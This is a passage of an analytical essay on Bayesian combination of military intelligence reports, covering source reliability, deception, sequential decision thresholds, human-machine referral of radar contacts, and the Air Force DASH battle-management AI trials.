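Adding the same positive number to the top and bottom of a fraction moves it towards 1, so doubt about a source always weakens its reports as evidence if the source can give false alarms. If the false-alarm rate f is zero, the added number r is zero too, and a report is as strong evidence as the event itself, even if the source misses most events.

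The invented ratio of 10 for the "Mode II" report fits this formula. Suppose fighters send the code half the time and airliners never do, so an aircraft that sent it would have to be a fighter. If operators detect the code 95 per cent of the time and pick up a stray signal 5 per cent of the time, the probability of the report is 0.50 for a fighter and 0.05 for an airliner. Near an airfield with parked military aircraft, the chance of a stray signal might be 20 per cent instead. The ratio would then fall from 10 to 2.9, and the final probability of a fighter in the example would drop from 90 to 72 per cent.

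Schum and Martin pointed out that the value of a report also depends on how rare the event is. An event with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10 under two hypotheses has the same likelihood ratio as one with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01. But if the source's hit rate h is 0.90 and its false-alarm rate f is 0.05, a report of the more common event has a ratio of 2.9 and a report of the rarer one only 1.4, because false alarms make up more of the reports of a rare event. Correcting a ratio for an unreliable source therefore requires the separate probabilities, but Edwards's team had asked for ratios because they could not estimate those probabilities.

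Estimators could instead judge the report's likelihood ratio directly, allowing for doubt about the source in their heads. Johnson tested this on 22 enlisted men who had recently trained as image interpreters. He told them how reliable a source was and how strongly its data bore on two hypotheses, and asked for the odds. Their odds were mostly too cautious, but generally too high with the least reliable sources. The men seemed to treat reliability as a multiplier.

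The multiplying rule is most inaccurate when an unreliable source reports an event that strongly favours one hypothesis. Suppose a source is right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the event happened, and it reports an event with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 under the two hypotheses. The event itself would favour the first hypothesis by 19 to 1, but the report favours it by only 2.1 to 1. The multiplying rule takes 0.7 times 19 and gives about 13 to 1. Johnson and Halpin reported that the men's odds had an average correlation of 0.31 with the correct odds, 0.65 with a simple multiplying rule and 0.80 with a more elaborate one.

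Johnson described two shortcuts that people might use in such problems. One is to treat the report as certainly true. The other is to judge the implications of the most likely state of affairs, then adjust the answer for doubt. *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) examines this second shortcut. Either would make a PIP's probabilities too extreme, because the computer would multiply ratios that were already too large.

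Military grading schemes do not supply h and f. NATO's standard for intelligence reports, as quoted by Valentina Dragos in a forum post, grades sources from A, "completely reliable", to E, "unreliable", with F for sources whose reliability nobody can judge. A lookout who reports every aircraft as hostile never misses an attacker, but his reports do not help distinguish attackers from other aircraft, and a single letter cannot express both facts. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) also reports experiments in which officers considered the credibility of the information more important than the reliability of the source, contrary to NATO doctrine.

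A source's usual performance may also be a poor guide to the accuracy of a single report. Biedermann draws this distinction for both human experts and machines in *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*. The *Vincennes* operator may have identified signals well on most days, but that average is little help in judging a reading he took with the receiver trained on the airfield.

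### Inference in stages

A report and an event form a chain of two links, and many military inferences have more. A satellite sees bridging equipment, which suggests that an army is deployed for an offensive, which in turn suggests an attack. If Bₖ are the possible deployments and the report depends only on the deployment, then

P(D|H) = Σₖ P(Bₖ|H) × P(D|Bₖ)

Suppose an army deploys offensively with probability 0.8 before an attack and 0.3 during an exercise, and that a satellite detects the equipment with probability 0.7 if the deployment is offensive and 0.2 if it is not. The probability of a report is then 0.60 before an attack and 0.35 during an exercise, a ratio of 1.7. The two links have ratios of 2.7 and 3.5, so the chain is weaker evidence than either link alone. David Schum, Charles Gettys, Clinton Kelly and Scott Barclay were among those who worked out the rules for such chains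 around 1970. Schum and Martin concluded that the position of the weak link makes no difference, provided that each event depends only on the one directly above it in the chain.

People seem to underestimate how much evidence weakens over several stages of inference. Johnson and Halpin asked 18 enlisted men to work out what type of division an enemy unit belonged to, given information about a division, a battalion or a company. The more stages the men had to reason through, the more extreme their answers became relative to the correct ones. This error is the opposite of conservatism, and it means a computer can help by combining the stages even when people can judge each one.

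Their institute also tried a three-stage system on intelligence officers, who read 50 messages about an army on manoeuvres and estimated how likely it was to attack, defend or withdraw. Officers who used the system gave the enemy's actual choice a higher probability, and identified it earlier, than those who didn't. But the experimenters had supplied the probabilities for the intermediate links, so the comparison may have favoured the system. Most of the officers expected the system to make their work faster and their conclusions easier to accept, but not more accurate.

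Staged systems are also vulnerable to misunderstandings about what a probability means. For vague reports, the Ohio State computer used a rule Dodson proposed in 1961. The rule averages over the possible facts behind a report, weighting each by the officer's probability for it. Suppose an officer says he is 70 per cent sure that a Mode II signal came from this aircraft, and the prior odds of a fighter are 1 to 20. If his 70 per cent already allows for how rare fighters are, averaging is correct and the probability of a fighter is 71 per cent. But he may mean only that signals of this quality are genuine rather than stray in the ratio 7 to 3, before considering what is in the sky. The correct probability is then 8 per cent. *A Model for which Dodson's Algorithm is Appropriate* (1973) describes Dodson's rule as the original formula for inference in stages and notes that it had caused problems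 of interpretation. The remedy is to ask about the signal and the traffic separately, and to include the prior odds exactly once in the calculation.

### Errors that accumulate

Even without repetition or false reports, no estimator's ratios are exactly right. Suppose each ratio is wrong by a constant bias b plus a random error of typical size s, both measured in natural logarithms. After n reports,

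total bias = n × b

typical random error = s × √n

Random errors grow more slowly than bias because some of them cancel. A bias of 0.1 per report overstates every ratio by about 10 per cent and, after 18 reports, multiplies the odds by e^1.8, or about 6. A random error of 0.3 per report, a factor of 1.35, grows to a typical factor of about 3.6 over the same 18 reports. If the correct odds were 4 to 1, random errors of this size could easily produce odds anywhere from 1.1 to 1 (a probability of 53 per cent) to 14 to 1 (93 per cent). With these values, bias exceeds the typical random error after nine reports.

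More data will eventually overcome random errors, because the true evidence grows in proportion to the number of reports. This can take a long time if the reports are weak. With a random error of 0.3 per report, it takes about 38 reports, each favouring the truth by a factor of 1.05, for their combined weight to equal the typical total error. More data do not overcome bias. If 60 reports each favour peace by a factor of 1.05, the correct odds are about 19 to 1 for peace. An estimator who leans towards war by 0.1 per report will instead calculate odds of about 22 to 1 for war, and he becomes more confident with every report.

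The square-root rule also assumes that one mistake has nothing to do with the next. If one person makes all the estimates, they probably share some misunderstanding of the enemy. When the errors on any two reports have a correlation of ρ, the typical total becomes

s × √(n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

A correlation of only 0.2 raises the factor for 18 reports from 3.6 to about 14.

Averaging several people's estimates of a log ratio reduces their independent errors, by half with four people, but does not correct a mistaken belief they all share. Another remedy is to shrink every ratio towards 1. If true log ratios vary around zero with a spread of t, and the estimates add independent errors of size s, the best correction multiplies each estimated log ratio by t² / (t² + s²). When t and s are equal, this halves the log ratio. Some of the caution that looked like a failing in the laboratory may therefore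 be sensible when the ratios are rough guesses.

### Prior odds in short episodes

If one commander begins with prior odds of 1 to 10 and another with 1 to 1,000, their odds will still differ by a factor of 100 after any number of the same reports. Edwards expected incoming data to outweigh the prior odds within minutes, but the commanders' probabilities converge only because both eventually come close to 1 or 0.

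The table shows what happens when every report has a ratio of 5.

| Reports | Probability from prior odds of 1:1,000 | Probability from prior odds of 1:10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.999 |

After three reports, the first commander thinks an attack is unlikely and the second is nearly sure of one, although they agree about every item of evidence. After six reports, the question is largely settled. Edwards's claim therefore depends on how many informative reports arrive, and elapsed time is a poor guide to that number. In his own warning-centre experiment, about nine-tenths of the likelihood ratios were close to neutral.

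Traffic counts can supply reasonable prior odds for an aircraft near a busy airfield, but no similar data exist for a surprise attack. One remedy is for the computer to show the combined likelihood ratio separately and calculate the prior odds needed to justify action. For example, three reports with a likelihood ratio of 5 each have a combined ratio of 125. If the action threshold is a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, the prior odds must be at least 9/125, or about 1 to 14. The commander then only has to judge whether an attack was more or less likely than that before the reports came in.

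A system that runs for weeks, carrying its odds forward from each report to the next, has a different problem. After a quiet month, the computer might hold odds of a million to one for peace, and it would need nine reports of ratio 5 before it considered war more likely than not. But the enemy may have decided on war this morning, and last week's quiet says little about that. If q is the probability that peace turns into war during an hour, the computer should update the probability of war, p, at the start of each hour:

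new p = p + (1 − p) × q

With q at one in a thousand, the odds for peace at the start of any hour can't exceed about 1,000 to 1, and five reports are enough, but somebody still has to choose q.

### Missing hypotheses

Likelihood ratios compare only the hypotheses on the list, so one of them can get a high probability even if it explains the evidence badly. Suppose a fighter would produce a certain set of reports with probability 0.01 and an airliner with probability 0.001. From even prior odds, the computer puts the probability of a fighter at 91 per cent. A military transport aircraft would produce the same reports with probability 0.5. If the list included it with a prior probability of only 1 per cent, the computer would put the transport at 48 per cent and the fighter at 47 per cent.

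The warning sign was that the reports were very improbable under both original hypotheses. A PIP that collects only ratios loses this sign, because probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 give the same ratio, 10, as 0.01 and 0.001. Edwards relied on people to notice when none of the listed hypotheses fitted. Until they did, the calculation treated the catch-all hypothesis, "some other explanation", as false. A display should include that assumption, for example as "fighter 91 per cent, if it is a fighter or an airliner".

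A designer can do better when reports come in fixed categories. If a report has four possible entries, the catch-all hypothesis can give each a probability of 0.25. A named hypothesis that fits will usually give the entries that arrive a higher probability than that. When those entries are improbable under every named hypothesis, the probability of the catch-all rises, and the computer can warn the commander that a hypothesis is missing, although it cannot identify which one.

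### Deception

An enemy can cause false reports to reach the machine. In the fictional world of Edwards's experiment, the early-warning radar could not distinguish jamming from natural interference, and the Russians had equipment that could make it show missiles that did not exist. According to the background material, they had never tried this, so the experiment did not test how a PIP would handle false reports of missiles.

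Deception breaks an assumption in Johnson's formula, which is that a source's errors do not depend on which hypothesis is true. An enemy who is about to attack has more reason to hide his movements than one who is not. Suppose an army looks quiet with probability 0.8 in peacetime and 0.2 before an attack. A report of quiet is then worth 4 to 1 for peace. If an attacker who would otherwise be visible can fake quiet with probability d, the report's probability before an attack rises to

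0.2 + 0.8d

At d = 0.5, the report favors peace by only 1.3 to 1. At d = 0.75, it favors neither hypothesis, and above that, quiet is evidence of an attack. Schum and Martin's more general formulas allow for this by letting h and f differ between hypotheses. Schum and Martin also show that silence, or a failure to produce evidence, can sometimes be at least as informative as an explicit statement. A radar site that suddenly goes blind may be informative too, if an attacker would want it blind.

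A single deception plan can also produce many reports that agree. Ten faked signs of attack with a ratio of 4 each would multiply the odds by about a million if the computer treated them as independent. Let δ be the probability that someone fakes the whole set although no attack is coming. The reports then have at least that probability without an attack, so

combined ratio ≤ 1/δ

Let δ be the chance of a deception or fault that could produce all ten reports. If δ is 1 per cent, the reports can multiply the odds by no more than 100. This limit is easy to program and needs only one extra judgement, the value of δ. But δ is hard to estimate, because a competent enemy will avoid deceptions that the defender has seen before.

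### Whether unaided people avoid these errors

Defenders of machine aggregation can reply that people without a machine face the same difficulties. Edwards considered a PIP "neither better nor worse" than existing systems at inventing hypotheses and possible acts. He was right, because a captain who has not thought of a transport aircraft cannot weigh that possibility either. A convincing false radar return also misleads the captain as readily as it misleads the computer. The reply holds for repetition too, as the court experiment showed. When two witnesses contradicted each other, participants who made overall judgements often treated the second statement as worthless, or even as support for the first. A watch that hears both "climbing" and "descending" could make the same mistake.

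The reply is weaker on the size of the error. Someone with an accuracy ratio of 0.3 who treats ten copies of a report with a likelihood ratio of 4 as independent evidence arrives at odds of 64 to 1, while the computer arrives at about a million to one. Both make the same mistake, but the person's conservatism keeps the error smaller and makes it easier for later reports to change their mind.

Dividing the work also removes a safeguard. An officer who hears every report may realise that two of them came from the same screen, or that no explanation on the list fits. A specialist who estimates ratios for radar reports alone is less likely to notice either, and the computer receives only his numbers. In Edwards's design, the remaining safeguard is the commander's veto, which Edwards hoped would seldom be needed. A network with separate figures for false reports would handle repetition and unreliable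 sources more dependably than a hurried officer, but only for faults and connections its designers had foreseen.

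## Speed against error when time is short

A commander who has correct posterior odds must still decide when to act on them. Another report would usually improve his estimate, but an attacker comes closer while he waits. He has to weigh the harm from a wrong decision against the harm from a late one.

### The action threshold

Suppose a commander can only fire or hold fire. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, such as shooting down an airliner, and M the loss from a miss, such as leaving an attacker free to strike. Both count only what he loses beyond the result of a correct decision. If p is the posterior probability of a threat, firing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F and holding fire has an expected loss of p × M. Firing is better when

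p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. In odds the rule is simpler: fire when the odds of a threat exceed F/M.

The invented aircraft example ended with odds of 9 to 1 for a fighter. Those odds justify firing if a false alarm (F) is less than nine times as bad as a miss (M). M is usually smaller than the loss of the ship, because a hostile fighter may not attack and its missile may fail. Suppose the commander thinks that losing his ship would be as bad as destroying an airliner. If a fighter left alone has one chance in four of sinking the ship, M is a quarter of F and the probability threshold for firing is 80 per cent. If it has one chance in ten, the threshold is 91 per cent, and a 90 per cent probability of a fighter is not quite enough.

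### The cost of waiting

The threshold applies to a commander who must decide now. If he can wait, he also needs to know how much he can expect the next report to improve his decision. Suppose that each report is right two times in three, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2 for or against a threat. Suppose also that a false alarm and a miss each cause a loss of 100 units, so the threshold is 50 per cent.

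At even odds, either decision has an expected loss of 50. One more report will move the probability of a threat to 67 or 33 per cent and reduce the expected loss to 33, so it is worth about 17 units. But once the probability is 67 per cent, a single further report is worth nothing. If it supports a threat, he fires, as he would have done without it. If it does not, the odds return to even and firing is still no worse than holding fire.

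Two further reports are worth having because, if both indicate no threat, the probability of a threat falls to 33 per cent and he should hold fire. Both reports indicate no threat 22 per cent of the time, and holding fire in those cases cuts his expected loss from 67 to 33 units, an average gain of 7.4 units across all cases.

Waiting also gives a real attacker time to strike. Let h be the chance that he strikes before the second report arrives. If the commander must wait for both reports, the delay adds about 59 × h units to his expected loss, and the wait is worthwhile only if h is below one in eight. The commander could do better by firing as soon as the first report supports a threat. A good rule therefore has to account for several future reports and let him stop waiting and decide after any of them.

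### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out such a rule during the Second World War. It has four steps when applied to a contact that may be a threat.

1. Choose the rates of false alarms, α, and misses, β, that are tolerable.
2. Calculate an upper limit, (1 − β)/α, and a lower limit, β/(1 − α).
3. Start at 1 and multiply by the likelihood ratio of each report as it arrives.
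4. If the product reaches the upper limit, declare a threat. If it reaches the lower limit, declare the contact harmless. Otherwise, take another report and return to step 3.

If the prior odds are even, the product equals the current odds of a threat. Otherwise, multiplying both limits by the prior odds gives the limits on the posterior odds.

The formula for the upper limit, A, comes from comparing how often threats and harmless contacts reach it. A series of reports that ends exactly at A is A times as probable from a threat as from a harmless contact. The series should end there with probability 1 − β for a threat and α for a harmless contact, so A must equal (1 − β)/α. The lower limit follows from the same comparison for contacts declared harmless. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, when reports are independent and of the same kind, no other test with these error rates needs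 fewer reports on average.

Take the reports that are right two times in three, and tolerate 1 per cent false alarms and 5 per cent misses. The upper limit is 0.95/0.01 = 95, and the lower limit is 0.05/0.99, or about 1/20. Each report doubles or halves the odds, so it is convenient to count in doublings. The upper limit is 6.57 doublings above the start, and the lower limit is 4.31 below it. When there is a real threat, a report adds a doubling two times in three and removes one the rest of the time, for an average gain of one third. The average number of reports is the average distance to the finish divided by this gain:

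(0.95 × 6.57 − 0.05 × 4.31) / (1/3) ≈ 18

A person needs nine minutes to supply the estimates for 18 reports at 30 seconds each, the pace Edwards thought would have suited his students better. A machine that takes one second per report needs 18 seconds. The same calculation for a harmless contact gives about 13 reports.

These figures are slightly too low, because each report doubles or halves the odds, so they overshoot the limits. The test ends when reports of a threat outnumber the others by seven, or when the others lead by five. When the threat is real, the test takes about 20 reports on average, and both error rates are below the tolerated rates. More than a fifth of real threats take over 25 reports, so a crew cannot base its plans on the average.

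A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means that the test classifies one harmless contact in a hundred as hostile, but far more than 1 per cent of the contacts it classifies as hostile may be harmless. If a ship meets 20,000 airliners for every 1,000 fighters, the test will classify 950 fighters and 200 airliners as hostile, and about one engagement in six will be a mistake. With these prior odds, a commander whose action threshold is 90 per cent would need a stricter upper limit of 180, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about half of one per cent and takes nearly 21 reports.

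### Tolerating more errors

The table shows how the average number of reports needed to reach a decision about a real threat changes with the tolerated error rate and the accuracy of the reports. It uses Wald's approximation and a miss rate of 5 per cent throughout.

| Reports that are right | Tolerated false alarms | Reports needed | At 30 seconds each | At 1 second each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 3 | 5% | 11.5 | just under 6 minutes | 11.5 seconds |
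| 2 in 3 | 1% | 18 | 9 minutes | 18 seconds |
| 2 in 3 | 0.1% | 27.5 | just under 14 minutes | 27.5 seconds |
| 60% | 1% | 52 | 26 minutes | 52 seconds |

Tolerating 5 per cent false alarms instead of 1 per cent saves more than three minutes if people supply the estimates, but only six or seven seconds if a machine does. There is therefore less reason to accept more errors when the estimator is fast. Because each report multiplies the odds, halving the false-alarm rate takes fewer than three extra reports. A machine could reduce false alarms to one in a thousand and still finish in under half a minute, if enough independent reports arrive.

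Small losses of accuracy are expensive. If a fraction q of reports are right, the average log odds that each report contributes towards the truth is

(2q − 1) × log[q / (1 − q)]

When q drops from 67 to 60 per cent, this falls by almost two-thirds, and the test needs 52 reports instead of 18. A person who cut his time per report from 30 seconds to ten but lost this much accuracy would save only about half a minute out of nine minutes.

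If all the reports were already available, a machine that is right 60 per cent of the time and takes a second per report would finish far sooner than a person who is right 67 per cent of the time and takes 30 seconds, even though the machine needs 52 reports and the person needs 18. But if the sensors supply a new independent report every ten seconds, 18 reports take three minutes to arrive and 52 take almost nine. The more accurate estimator then finishes first, even if it takes several seconds longer over each report.

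### Deadlines

The *Vincennes* captain had about three minutes and forty seconds, enough time for seven reports at 30 seconds each. With seven reports, Wald's test would have reached one of its limits for only about one real threat in fifteen. At the deadline, the commander has to decide on the evidence he has. He can set how many of the seven reports must point to a threat before he fires, but no threshold would achieve the error rates in the example.

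| Fire if at least this many of seven reports indicate a threat | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 17% | 17% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 43% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 74% |

With only seven reports of this quality, keeping false alarms below 1 per cent means missing three threats in four. Faster arithmetic cannot change these figures, and a faster estimator could do so only if there were more reports to process.

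When the number of remaining reports is known, the limits for stopping should move closer together as the deadline approaches. Suppose the action threshold is at even odds and each report can at most halve the odds of a threat. If the odds are already 8 to 1 and three reports remain, waiting for them cannot give the commander a reason to hold fire. The same is true at 4 to 1 with two reports left, and at 2 to 1 with one left. The lower limit rises towards even odds in the same way. If waiting is also dangerous, the limits should be even closer together.

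The two limits are not equally binding, however. A commander who has judged a contact harmless can change his mind while he still has time to fire, but he cannot recall a missile that has hit an airliner. If waiting does no harm before the deadline, he should keep taking reports until then, even when they seem unlikely to matter. He might fire earlier because he does not know exactly when the attacker will strike, or because other contacts need his attention. The captain of the *Vincennes* faced this choice when he held his fire at 20 miles and waited until 10.

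### What faster aggregation saves

A PIP can't work faster than people can estimate likelihood ratios, however fast its computer is. Suppose an officer spends 30 seconds judging each report and five more seconds revising the odds in his head. A computer that revises the odds instantly would cut the time for 18 reports from ten and a half minutes to nine.

The larger saving comes from needing fewer reports. The poker-chip students gave a chip with a true ratio of 2.33 only about half its proper weight in log odds. An officer who treated reports with a ratio of 2 in the same way, and waited until he felt the odds had reached 95 to 1, would need about 39 reports. At 30 seconds each, they would take almost 20 minutes, compared with nine minutes for a PIP that used correct ratios. The extra reports would also reduce his errors well below the tolerated rates. A commander who knew how cautious the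 officer was could get some of the same saving without a computer by telling him to stop at lower odds.

Several people can also estimate at once. If all 18 reports are waiting, five estimators can deal with them in four rounds, or two minutes. Judging the ratios before the engagement removes almost all of the delay, but only for the kinds of report that officers foresaw.

### Choosing which contacts to refer to a person

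A watch often has more contacts than its people can examine. One solution is to let a machine classify most of them and refer the rest to a person. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, tested a method for choosing which ones to refer. For each contact, the machine compares the expected loss if it decides with the expected loss if the person decides. Both depend on the probability the machine has calculated, and the second also depends on how many contacts the person already has to examine. The machine refers the contacts for which this would reduce expected loss the most. It repeats the calculation for every permissible workload and chooses the workload with the lowest total loss.

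To find out how workload affects accuracy, the researchers had volunteers classify objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile. Clicking an object showed details such as its speed, altitude and electronic emissions, and the volunteers used a printed decision tree to classify it. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would correctly identify 87 per cent of hostile objects and mislabel 4.6 per cent of non-hostile ones as hostile. In trials before the experiment, classifying each object took between 9 and 15 seconds. The volunteers then completed 24 two-minute rounds, each with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. For any object they had not reached, the system chose between the two labels effectively at random, with equal odds.

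A simple model matched the measured rates to within ten percentage points. In the model, a person takes 12 seconds per object, completes ten in two minutes, and leaves the rest to chance. With 15 objects, this gives a detection rate of about 75 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 20 per cent. If the model is right, overload causes errors mainly because some objects go unexamined.

The following figures come from applying the experiment's penalties, 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a miss, to that model. These penalties put the action threshold at 40 per cent.

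| Machine's probability that the object is hostile | Expected loss if the machine decides | If a person with up to ten objects decides | If a person with 15 objects decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.65 |
| 40% | 4.80 | 0.84 | 2.16 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.44 | 2.89 |

Human judgement is most valuable near the threshold, where the machine's decision is little better than a guess. When the machine gives a 90 per cent probability that a contact is hostile, human review makes matters worse, even with plenty of time, because the person misses 13 per cent of hostile objects. This result assumes that the person ignores the machine's evidence. If he could combine the machine's probability with his own observations using Bayes' rule, a second look could not increase the expected loss except by taking time from other contacts.

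In the main experiment, 14 volunteers classified objects referred to them under two policies. One referred seven objects at random from each batch of 30. The other selected objects by expected reduction in loss and rarely referred more than nine. The machine classified the rest with a cruder decision tree, which correctly identified 81 per cent of hostile objects and misclassified 18 per cent of harmless ones as hostile. The selective policy had a lower average loss, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference (p ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹²). In separate simulations, its loss was at least 15 per cent lower than that of random referral, and a version that kept the person's workload constant did almost as well.

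Random referral is a weak baseline, since few navies would choose which contacts to check at random. The measured effect of workload may also be too small. Kaza and colleagues discarded the data of ten of the 28 people in the first experiment because they had completed less than 55 per cent of their tasks, whereas a real watch has to work with its slowest operators.

### The DASH trials

The United States Air Force has tested how much time machines can save in planning. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, bring military battle managers and software developers together in Las Vegas for two weeks. The first trial concerned a function called "Perceive Actionable Entity", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. This function recommends possible actions against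 a target. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that the tools made a command staff's decisions seven times as fast.

DASH 2, in July 2025, tested how weapons were chosen for targets already identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that machines made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people, and were about as accurate. The published speed figures differ widely. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the trials, said that recommendations came 16 times as fast. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* compared ten seconds for a machine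 with 16 minutes for a person, a ratio of 96. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a figure of about 400. The figures probably measure different things, such as the time to a recommendation and the number of plans produced per hour.

The machines' plans were fast but not always usable. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on Ohlund's team, said that some of them left out necessary factors. Some, for example, proposed infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, although Ohlund said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

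Machines can also produce more options than a commander has time to check. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need 50 minutes to check those for a single problem. The machines ranked their recommendations, so a commander wouldn't have to check them all, but would then depend on the ranking as well as the plans.

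In the DASH 3 trial in September 2025, people and machines produced complete courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. The operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account of the trial, reported that people typically took about 19 minutes and that evaluators judged 48 per cent of their plans viable and tactically valid. Machines took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable. Henley also quoted Ohlund's estimate that machines were "up to 90% faster", which would mean about two minutes if 19 minutes was the baseline.

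The comparison sets the best of several systems, at 97 per cent, against people in general, at 48 per cent. Henley gave no scores for the other systems, so a buyer cannot tell how well a typical one would do. The conditions also favoured the machines. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said the trial deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most were specialists in air operations, but the problems included a drifting naval vessel and an unexplained electromagnetic signal. They had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents. The company with the best system had the same documents, but it had reorganised all the data for its software beforehand.

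Still, the result is impressive for a planning tool. Real operations also present unfamiliar problems under stress, and software that stores every missile's range would help. It is less clear whether the software would keep its lead with incomplete and contradictory data. In DASH 3, weather was a factor only when staff announced its effects, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. He also said that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out.

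Later trials have not produced better measurements. In May 2026, the Air Force combined three functions in a larger trial called MASH. A captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could complete five or six in that time with the tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quoted Ohlund as saying that analysis of the results was still under way. Another DASH trial followed in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Henley's account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space force integration*, contains no figures for speed or accuracy, but Ohlund said there that future trials would present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

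None of the published scores measures inference over competing hypotheses. DASH 2 and DASH 3 began after someone had decided what the target or problem was. A system that chooses the best missile in ten seconds will do so just as quickly if that person has mistaken an airliner for a target. Ohlund described the MASH tools as identifying and categorising "potential entities", which sounds closer to inference, but Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, defined the same function as recommending actions against a target.

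Faster planning also makes slow inference more noticeable. If a headquarters needs nine minutes to identify a threat and 19 to plan a response, reducing the planning to one minute cuts the total from 28 minutes to ten. Identification then takes nine of those ten minutes, so anyone who wants to save more time will try to shorten it next.

### The competitive argument for speed

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief presents the case for removing people from some decisions. Military writers often describe a decision as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Software can reduce the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the loop still runs at human speed if a person makes the decision. If an adversary lets machines complete the whole loop, its loop could run orders of magnitude faster. Human review would then protect against mistakes but put the side that keeps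 it at a disadvantage.

The article draws its evidence mainly from cyber defence. According to an industry tracker it cites, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack exploiting it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who takes several days to approve a repair may therefore be attacked before it takes effect. The author does not extend this conclusion directly to lethal weapons, where the stakes are "final", and explicitly does not recommend rushing into full autonomy there.

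That distinction corresponds to a difference in F, the loss from a false alarm. An unnecessary software repair may interrupt a service for an hour before someone reverses it. If the loss from an undetected attack would be 20 times as large, the action threshold is below 5 per cent, and immediate automatic action makes sense on weak evidence. Nobody can reverse the destruction of an airliner, so the threshold for firing is much higher, however fast the computer is, and the decision needs more reports.

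Supporters of faster systems can answer that a miss is sometimes just as final. A ship that waits to rule out a false alarm may intercept a missile too late and sink. This argument is stronger when delay would cause more damage. It is strong in the last seconds before a missile hits, and weaker for a command whose forces could survive the first blow and respond an hour later. Moving ships out of range or protecting aircraft on the ground can reduce the damage caused by waiting, and so the pressure to automate the decision.

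A commander can also act quickly without doing anything irreversible. Turning the ship, sending another warning or preparing a weapon does little harm if the contact turns out not to be a threat, so each of these acts has its own low threshold. A machine could start them on weak evidence while reports continue to arrive, and firing could keep its high threshold. But an opponent may mistake preparation for the start of an attack.

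Competition can lead each side to use the time that machines save to act sooner rather than to reduce errors. In the example with reports that are right two times in three, a machine can confirm a threat in 18 seconds if it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless contacts, or in 11.5 seconds if it wrongly flags 5 per cent. A navy that fears being six seconds too late may choose the faster setting. If its opponent does the same, a false alarm on either side can start a real exchange of fire. The computer on the side attacked first can then correctly identify the incoming missiles without detecting that they were launched by mistake.

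## When the machine supplies the likelihoods too

Edwards relied on people for likelihoods that nobody could calculate, but he conceded that recorded frequencies are better than human estimates when they exist. A navy that has recorded how often airliners and fighters fail to answer a radio warning does not need an officer to estimate the likelihood ratio. In some later systems, a computer therefore turns each sensor reading into evidence and combines the results, without anyone judging individual reports.

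### What a navy can count

*An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017), a report for Australia's defence research organisation, sorts the evidence about a threat into proximity, capability and intent. For proximity, a computer can calculate how close a contact will come, and how soon, from its course and speed. Evidence of capability comes largely from sensors, which help to identify the type of contact and so its likely weapons and range. Judgements of intent depend on behaviour, location and the political climate, and Hammond calls them "largely subjective".

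The result may depend mostly on a probability that nobody can estimate by counting cases. In Hammond's small illustrative Bayesian network, a contact is capable of attack with probability 0.9, and a capable contact has hostile intent with probability 0.7. The probability of a threat is then 66 per cent, and would fall to 15 per cent if the figure for intent were 0.07. Sensor records might support the 0.9, but nobody can use them to choose between the two figures for intent.

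Counts also tend to cover only one side of a likelihood ratio, since a navy sees thousands of airliners and hardly any attacks. Suppose a ship has tracked 200 airliners, none of which turned towards it and accelerated, and ten practice attacks, six of which did. The raw frequencies give an infinite ratio. A common remedy is to add one imaginary case of each outcome to each group, which gives (7/12)/(1/202), or about 118. With 2,000 airliners and still no such turn, the ratio would be about 1,170. The longer record justifies a higher ratio, but the estimate for attacks still rests on ten flights by the navy's own pilots, and an enemy may fly differently.

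### From a sensor reading to an identification

*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) describes a system from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that identifies contacts automatically. The system uses belief masses, which, unlike ordinary probabilities, can be assigned to a set of hypotheses without being divided among them. Given a report that a contact has wings, it can assign mass to "airliner or fighter" and leave open which it is.

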